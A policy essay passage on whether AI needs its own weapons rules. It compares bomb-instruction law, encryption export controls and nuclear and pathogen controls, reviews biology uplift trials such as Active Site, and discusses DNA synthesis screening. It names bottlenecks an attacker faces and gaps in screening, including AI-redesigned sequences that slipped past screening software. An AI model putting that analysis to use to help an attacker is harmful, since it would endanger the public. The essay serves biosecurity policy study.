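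Her first draft applied to anyone with reason to know that their information could be used to make a bomb, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995). An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer pointed out that this would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma bomb. The version the Senate passed in June 1995 was already narrower, applying only to people who intended the information to be used in a crime or knew that it would be.

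Even that proposal took four more years to become law. House and Senate negotiators removed it from what became the 1996 antiterrorism act and substituted a study, so the act put controls on pathogens but not on instructions. The Senate attached the proposal to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, and negotiators removed it both times. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* describes another attempt in 1999, a month after the school massacre in Littleton, Colorado, which people had linked to bomb information online. The proposal passed that year as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, Kerr-McGee.

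The Justice Department's 1997 study found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions for making bombs and even weapons of mass destruction, and that criminals had probably used such instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department still concluded that the constitutional right to free speech would rule out an indiscriminate ban on them. The government can rarely punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous. It has much more freedom to punish speech that is part of a crime, such as coaching an accomplice.

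The resulting law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), follows that distinction. It is a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law applies equally to books, lectures and websites, which makes it a clear example of generalist legislation.

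The law has had some use. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who had explained online how to make explosives, pleaded guilty under it and went to prison. Because it covers only people who intend an attack or know that a recipient is planning one, it puts almost no burden on honest publishers, but it also leaves most of the instructions available. It would rarely apply to an AI company, since a company that releases a model doesn't normally want an attack and doesn't know which of its users is planning one. Courts haven't settled how far a model's answers count as speech, so it's unclear whether a rule on developers would face the same objections as Feinstein's first draft.

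### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. According to the Knight Institute essay, the government also proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that it could always read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software.

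Prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules also produced some odd results. In 1994 the State Department let people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but refused a licence for a floppy disk of the same code. Protesters wore the code of another encryption program on T-shirts.

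US export controls on encryption burdened software companies and their customers. To sell abroad more easily, American firms shipped products with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995 a French student broke the encryption in the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using idle time on his colleagues' computers. In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers could still be tricked into using this weak encryption, which allowed an eavesdropper to read traffic that people believed was secure.

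Executive action and court rulings removed most US export controls on encryption. President Clinton took civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996, a federal appeals court treated source code as protected expression in 1999, and the Commerce Department lifted most of the remaining limits in January 2000. Some reporting duties and bans on exports to hostile countries remain. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

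The encryption controls may have helped American intelligence agencies while they lasted, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. That benefit came from delaying the spread of stronger encryption. Determined users could get around the rules from the start, and people planning an attack were more likely than ordinary users to do so.

### What a control point needs in order to work

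The nuclear regime had four advantages that the encryption controls lacked:

- **A scarce input.** An attacker can't build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither is easy to make. Encryption required only mathematics and an ordinary computer.
- **Few suppliers.** Not many countries can enrich uranium, so a handful of governments can agree on whom to supply. Any competent programmer could supply encryption.
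- **Limited harm to legitimate use.** A power station runs perfectly well with inspectors visiting. Weak encryption was worse for everybody who used it.
- **Slow erosion.** Enrichment remained difficult for decades. A copy of a program cost nothing and could cross a border in seconds.

The chemical and pathogen rules fall somewhere in between, as does their record. Chemical ingredients aren't scarce, but bulk production is fairly concentrated and inspection costs industry little. The rules work least well where an ingredient is too common to monitor. Live pathogens are hard for an outsider like Harris to get, but an insider can grow more of them, and they can also be collected from nature.

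Five cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary or sufficient. Motives also differed. States wanted nuclear weapons for security, which other states could offer them in exchange, but nobody can make that bargain with an apocalyptic sect. The conditions also don't measure how much is at stake. A government might reasonably accept a leaky control on a technology that could kill millions but reject an equally leaky one on a technology that helps thieves.

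The cases suggest that controls can also erode for political reasons. Uranium is as hard to enrich as it was in 2024, yet the IAEA lost track of Iran's stock because of a war and a political dispute. The American chemical site programme expired because legislators failed to renew it. A control point needs someone to keep funding it even through years without an incident.

### Does "one of many" mean "no rules of its own"?

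Much of what people call general governance is a set of rules that governments wrote for one technology at a time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to particular elements, and the US select agent rules apply to a list of named organisms. American law also regulates nuclear reactors before anyone can misuse them, because a company needs a licence to build one. AI's resemblance to these technologies would be a strange reason for AI alone to have no such rules.

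A generalist can reply that all these rules cover physical things, and the third premise of the argument says controls belong there. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want better tracking of dangerous materials. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The objection to AI rules becomes that they try to control software and information, which governments have been bad at controlling, rather than that they single out a technology. The encryption and bomb-instruction cases support this new objection well.

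The precedents of bomb recipes and encryption apply more closely to open-weight AI models than to models that companies run on their own computers. Once a bomb recipe, a copy of the encryption program PGP or an open-weight model is on the internet, its publisher can no longer control it. Restrictions on open-weight models would therefore have much in common with the encryption controls. A company that runs a model on its own computers handles every request and can refuse a customer, as a chemical supplier can, though how long that would matter depends on how quickly others publish comparable models. Encryption was also an unusual thing to restrict because it was itself a defence. Some AI models are useful for defence too, especially in computer security, but refusing to coach a beginner in making a pathogen takes little away from the public.

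In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a government measure is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The NPT has the first two signs, and the select agent rules, which bind thousands of honest scientists, have them to a degree. But both went through legislatures or formal ratification, and most people now regard them as ordinary. This suggests that the third sign deserves more weight than the other two. A rule on AI developers that Congress had debated and passed would resemble these precedents more than an emergency order imposing the same duties.

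Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about a slippery slope, in which each restriction on AI leads to demands for a stricter one. The historical evidence is mixed. They note that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about a larger surveillance apparatus, and the select agent rules expanded from covering shipments to covering possession within six years. But Feinstein's proposal shrank each time it was examined, and the encryption controls collapsed. Free speech was the obstacle in both cases, and it has protected publishers much better than it has protected owners of dangerous materials.

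### Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats compared

AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction depends on which input an attacker lacks and whether a model can provide it.

| Threat | Scarcest input | Existing control | What AI could supply | Likely deaths from a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | NPT inspections, export controls, guarded stores | Engineering advice, but no material | Tens of thousands or more in a city |
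| Chemical | Ingredients in quantity, and skilled production and delivery | Chemical Weapons Convention, export licences | Technical advice and troubleshooting | From a handful to over a thousand |
| Biological | Practical skill, more than materials | Select agent rules, export controls, patchy checks on DNA orders | Coaching through the work, and help with design | Few in most cases, but possibly millions if the germ is contagious |
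| Cyber | Skilled people's time, and flaws that nobody has fixed | Criminal law, security updates, limits that AI companies set | Much of the attack itself | Usually none, though more if essential services fail for long |

AI changes least in the nuclear row. A perfect tutor in bomb design would still leave a terrorist without uranium, and inspectors and guards would still be in his way. A government worried about nuclear terrorism would therefore get more from paying its IAEA dues than from regulating chatbots. (A state that already has the material could benefit more from engineering help, but that is a different problem from small groups.)

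Better advice could help people make chemical weapons, since even trained people make mistakes in production. But the harm from a chemical attack is roughly limited by how much of the chemical the attacker makes and how well they spread it. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but it killed 14 people in Tokyo, counting a victim who died in 2020. The 2013 attack in Syria killed many hundreds, perhaps over 1,400, but an army carried it out with rockets.

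Unlike a nuclear attack, a cyberattack is made of software, so an AI model can largely carry it out by itself. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. He expects them to grow more capable as models advance, until most cyberattacks are led by AI. OpenAI rates its own models for cyber capability, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models for it, sometimes before their release.

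A large gain in cyber capability need not cause a similar rise in deaths. A cyberattack kills only through machines that people depend on to stay alive, and staff can often run those machines by hand or send patients elsewhere. In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but the official inquiry received no reports of harm to patients. Companies can also send a fix to millions of computers within days, far faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have for years been better than any human at finding certain flaws, and that defenders made them a routine part of their work. They concede that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline in the early days of the internet.

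Cyberattacks can still cause deaths. A London hospital trust concluded that delays from a 2024 ransomware attack contributed to a patient's death, and in 2017 hackers tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A blackout lasting weeks in winter could kill many people. These risks are reasons to protect hospitals, power grids and factories, and perhaps to regulate AI for economic reasons. Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems, but considers them much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

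Biology is different because the scarcest input is skill, which a model might supply, and because a contagious germ spreads by itself, so the harm doesn't depend on how much the attacker makes. Amodei adds that defence is slow, since officials must detect an outbreak and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities once confined to state programmes are spreading because of cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as AI. If materials and equipment become easier to get, skill becomes a larger share of what holds an attacker back, and the case for a rule on AI depends heavily on how much of that skill a model can teach.

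## How much does AI add to what an attacker can already do?

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. This captures only part of AI's marginal risk, because these experiments can't measure how many people want to kill or how long they would persist.

### How to measure marginal risk

The comparison group largely decides how impressive AI looks. Against people working from memory, even a poor chatbot would do well. Most studies therefore let the control group use the internet. The usual measure is a ratio:

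uplift = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed without it

However, a ratio does not show the starting point. An uplift of 2 could mean that the success rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent.

The results depend just as much on the choice of task. Multiple-choice questions about viruses are easy to mark but test only knowledge. Growing living cells takes weeks but also tests manual skill and observation. In some studies, participants write a plan of attack and experts grade it, but a plan can score twice as high as another and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. None of these tasks covers everything an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

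Finishing a sequence of tasks is much rarer than succeeding at any one of them, because a single failure can stop the work. Suppose a job has five independent steps and a beginner has a 60 per cent chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the chance of finishing more than doubles to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. But if only 5 per cent of people can get through one of the steps, help with the other four cannot raise the share who finish above 5 per cent.

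### Early comparisons with a web search

In 2023 and 2024, sceptics often said that chatbots added nothing to a web search. They could cite two studies, both published in January 2024. In the first, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. In the second, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, which means that chance alone could easily have produced it.

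These results don't rule out that chatbots helped. A small study can miss a real effect, and OpenAI's figures leaned towards a modest benefit. The models tested are also several generations out of date, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help at the laboratory bench. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, while earlier bench studies had ten or fewer. About half studied biology, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

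A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and ingredients to use. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

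The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site gives these success rates for the separate tasks, to which the last row adds the trial's main result:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
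|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. That gives an uplift of 0.79, which taken literally would mean that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed. But so few people succeeded that moving one success from the internet group to the AI group would have raised the uplift to 1.23. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

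The trial was too small to answer the question because the tasks proved much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

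The separate tasks offer somewhat better evidence, and most of it favours AI. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also grew cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and the equivalent difference among all participants narrowly missed significance.

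### What the 1.4 estimate can exclude

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

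Given the interval, mid-2025 AI models probably didn't triple the average novice's chance of success at a typical task under the trial's conditions. But the interval includes a doubling, no effect, and a fall of a quarter. Under the trial's statistical model, the probability of some benefit from AI was about 86 per cent.

The estimate of 1.4 is for a single task. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore shows no sign that small gains at each step compound into a large one overall, as they did in the five-step example. This may be because DNA assembly was a severe bottleneck and the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse.

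The trial also tests one of the assumptions behind the estimates of how many people could attack. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumes in his AI scenario that AI would enable an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to produce a complex virus. Applying the top of the modelled range for the core sequence to the internet group's success rate gives about 15 per cent, a rise of roughly nine percentage points. His assumed increase is therefore slightly larger than the trial makes plausible for mid-2025 models, even though the trial's tasks were easier than producing a complex virus. However, he meant the scenario to describe future models, which may be much better.

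A ratio measured in this laboratory doesn't apply to the general public, however. Because 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate only about fifteenfold. The hundredfold increase in the earlier illustration could occur only among people with a much lower starting rate.

The artificial conditions probably biased the result in both directions. Active Site made the work easier than an attacker's by supplying the materials and the laboratory, simplifying some tasks and never asking anyone to combine them into a complete project. But participants were paid by the hour, couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker would have more time and a stronger motive.

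Most experts had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the result from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The result led some forecasters to slightly lower their estimates of the risk of an epidemic.

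### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

The records of what participants did in the trial suggest a more complicated explanation for its result than the common one, that biology depends on practical skill a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological attacks and accidents. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with their laboratory notebooks.

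They concentrated on DNA assembly, which begins with a step that needs no manual skill. Participants had to examine sequences on a computer and choose the right pieces from a supplied collection. According to the original trial's records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the manual work.

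But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41 per cent). About two-thirds of the 48 failures therefore involved a mistake that somebody could have caught at a computer.

This was partly because the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little way of spotting such errors. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

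The 41 per cent figure probably overestimates how well novices would do with perfect advice, because those who chose the right pieces may also have been the most skilled in the laboratory, and some who chose the wrong ones would have failed anyway. Still, the analysis weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that novices mainly lacked practical skill and better models would therefore make little difference. If bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, better models could help quite a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written questions. Their analysis did not test the improved advice in a laboratory, so it gives a reason to expect more uplift but does not measure it.

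### Much larger gains at a keyboard

AI of the same generation helps novices far more when they work only on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks. The team was mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies training data for them. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or without.

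AI raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is the increase in the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is clearly larger than in Active Site's laboratory and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

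In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 28 per cent on a test of problem-solving in virology, compared with 5 per cent for novices without it and 22 per cent for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This doesn't show that AI makes novices equal to experts, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did the written tests, so the result also depends heavily on how typical those ten were.

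The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. The novices were apparently ignoring good answers, asking poor questions, or both. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models alone score between 55 and 61 per cent on the virology test, about as well as teams of top virologists.

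In a smaller trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those using the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues write that the company's trials contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. The scores measured the quality of written plans, so the result doesn't mean that AI made anyone 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon.

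### "It is all on the internet"

AI companies often respond to such worries by saying that the information is already public. In 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice relevant to biological weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with the internet also relies on the information being public.

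The scientists reply that, besides retrieving documents, a chatbot can combine scattered facts, fit them to a particular purpose and raise matters the user hadn't considered. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". His account is alarming, but it is one expert's anecdote, with no comparison group. An expert can recognise good advice, which the Active Site trial suggests novices often can't do.

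Uplift studies test the objection that the information is already public more directly, because their control groups have internet access. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI still more than tripled accuracy, so people evidently fail to find, understand or combine much of what is public.

The same study found an exception in one long virology task, where people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent, effectively a tie. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, which was finding it. The result is only suggestive, because they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer. But it fits the idea that AI helps beginners with such a task mainly by leading them to the right source.

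A stronger version of the objection is that AI does make information easier to find, but information was never the main obstacle. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera points out that methods for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago, and sees tacit knowledge as the real barrier.

### Where tacit knowledge enters

Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly. Her main example is pipetting, which means moving tiny amounts of liquid with a precise dropper. Students may need more than 50 attempts to get even this simple-sounding task right.

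Active Site's results on pipetting only partly support her. So many participants struggled at first that the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on to the next tasks. By the end, about 80 per cent had met the full standard without a teacher, and AI made almost no difference. Participants also did better than expected at growing cells, even without AI, although the study's designers had thought this would depend heavily on practical skill. Both skills are hard at first but become much easier after several weeks of practice.

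Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, and that learning to recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adjust a method to local conditions may take months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

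The essay's ladder of skills is convincing, but its conclusion goes further than the evidence. It cites the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biology. Most of these people had teachers, but an attacker working in secret would have to manage without them. In the Active Site trial, only about 6 per cent of unsupervised novices finished a simplified sequence of tasks, even with everything supplied. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist, and its biological attacks still failed. SecureBio produced this essay, the transcript analysis and part of the computer study, so the three are less independent than they might look.

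The ladder helps explain why results from written tests differ from results in the lab. In a written test, the model receives a clear question, usually in an expert's vocabulary, and only has to answer it. In the lab, a novice must notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, judge the reply and act on it. AI can supply much of the expert judgement near the top of the ladder, but only if the novice gives it the right information. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

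Some of these obstacles may shrink even if people's laboratory skills don't improve. Models can become better at asking for missing details, and people can become better at using models. Robots can also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. After the model had used error messages to correct its programming errors, the robot assembled DNA in all three attempts. Three attempts aren't many, and someone had to provide the robot and prepare the experiment. But people don't need a skill themselves if a robot can supply it, so the protection that tacit knowledge gives will depend partly on who can get access to automated laboratories.

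### AI that designs new biology

Uplift studies mostly test whether a chatbot can help people follow a known method. But AI biological design tools could produce a design no biologist has made before.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, have already used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genetic sequences in roughly the way chatbots are trained on text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. AI can therefore write the complete genome of a simple virus, which goes well beyond suggesting a change to an existing one.

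The bacteriophage work with Evo is much weaker evidence about human disease. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and scientists can test thousands of them in a dish of bacteria, which they could never do with a human virus. The genomes involved are also very short. Bacteriophages also have medical uses because they can kill harmful bacteria. SFist reports that Brian Hie, a scientist who worked with Evo, told the New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins.

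Design tools help experts more than novices because they supply only a sequence. The user still has to choose a sensible target, judge which designs look promising, build them and find out which ones work. A person who can't follow an established protocol gains nothing from an untested design. A skilled biologist might use a design tool to attempt something that existing vaccines and lists of controlled pathogens don't cover. These tools help far fewer people than chatbots do, but they could increase the maximum harm a capable group could cause.

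General-purpose models are also becoming able to do some design work. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested how well they could design mutations, entirely on computers. The average score rose from 0.36 when models answered in one go to 0.48 when they could use scientific software over several rounds. This compares models with and without tools, not people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it suggests that a chatbot could eventually operate a specialist tool for someone who doesn't know how, which would make the distinction between expert and novice users less reliable.

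There is especially little evidence on how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. A researcher from the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the research is new. He wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. OpenAI's 2024 test weakly suggested that experts gain more from AI than students do, but it involved only written answers.

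### What developers conclude, and what nobody has tested

AI companies have to make decisions before this evidence is complete. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This is a cautious standard, because weak tests could leave a company unable to rule out the risk even for a model that gives no useful help.

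Anthropic judges separately whether its models could help with weapons that people have made before and with novel ones. The separation makes sense because the novice trials provide evidence about the first kind of help and very little about the second. But Anthropic is judging its own products, based partly on tests that outsiders can't repeat. A company has a commercial reason to understate a danger that might delay a release, and critics also suspect companies of exaggerating dangers to make their models sound powerful.

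Recent tests have become more ambitious, but they still don't take place in a real laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes what OpenAI published about the biological abilities of its GPT-6.2 models. In one test, a model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, a model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. Simulations can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real laboratory. In the robot experiment, the model succeeded more often with the real machine than in the manufacturer's simulator, apparently because it hadn't always checked its work in the simulator.

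Public evidence from randomised laboratory trials seems to cover models only up to summer 2025. The Active Site trial began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, among others. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, so the trial barely tested them. It didn't cover any specialised biological design tools or any models released in 2026, including GPT-6.2. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as yet to be done.

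Part of the delay is unavoidable, because running a trial takes much longer than launching a product. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Its author thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, and he proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model.

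After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030, which would be a slow improvement. But they made those predictions before the transcript analysis attributed many of the failures to advice that newer models get right. The same forecasters had also greatly overestimated how many of the AI group would finish the first trial.

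## Would controls on materials, and better defences, be enough without rules on AI?

A novice who has learned everything a chatbot can teach about viruses still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments can intervene now, without strong controls on AI development, at the steps where an attacker must procure materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit knowledge. They want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps before an attacker does.

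These controls work however the attacker got his plan, even if it came from a chatbot built in a country with no rules on AI. Vaccines and other defences also save lives in natural epidemics, so a government benefits from paying for them even if no attack ever comes.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as a precedent. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at issuing fixes. The answer was these defences rather than restrictions on access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful.

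They also argue that restricting models is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. The contrast is weaker in biology, because much of their own programme also depends on one chokepoint, DNA synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical genetic material.

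### How a company screens a DNA order

Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA online. In 2002 researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically, which showed that the same service could help someone make a pathogen. Private groups wrote screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice.

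A careful company now handles an order in roughly four steps:

1. **Check the sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match to something dangerous is a "sequence of concern".
2. **Check the customer.** A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match proves nothing by itself. The company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
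3. **Decide, and report if necessary.** The company makes the DNA or refuses. If it can't resolve its concerns, it tells the authorities.
4. **Keep records.** If something dangerous turns up later, investigators can trace it to whoever ordered it. Knowing this may also put some people off.

Benchtop synthesisers print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company receives a DNA order it could refuse. Guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, therefore recommends that manufacturers verify who is buying a machine and identify sequences of concern before the machine makes them.

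Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening orders is costly, delays some of them and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips screening may win the order instead. He concludes that the government should make screening compulsory.

DNA synthesis does fairly well on one of the conditions that made nuclear controls work and poorly on two. Screening orders does little harm to legitimate users, most of whom never order anything suspicious. But hundreds of suppliers sell synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines may weaken screening further as they improve.

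Screening is also imperfect where it exists. Tests have found gaps in how providers screen orders. Researchers have also used AI-redesigned sequences to expose weaknesses in screening software, which its developers later patched. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based on fixed lists of dangerous sequences may quickly become obsolete as AI improves. Controls on materials apply whatever technology an attacker uses, but how well they work depends partly on what AI can do, so somebody has to keep improving them.

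### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). It replaced a framework from 2024 that relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

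- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The earlier framework would have started with a threshold of 200 nucleotides and lowered it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NSTM-6 is also stricter about machines. A new benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. NIST will also test screening software and suppliers by posing as an attacker.

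Penalties for a violation can include immediate loss of federal funding and ineligibility for further funding for up to five years. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, universities have a strong reason to monitor which suppliers their laboratories use.

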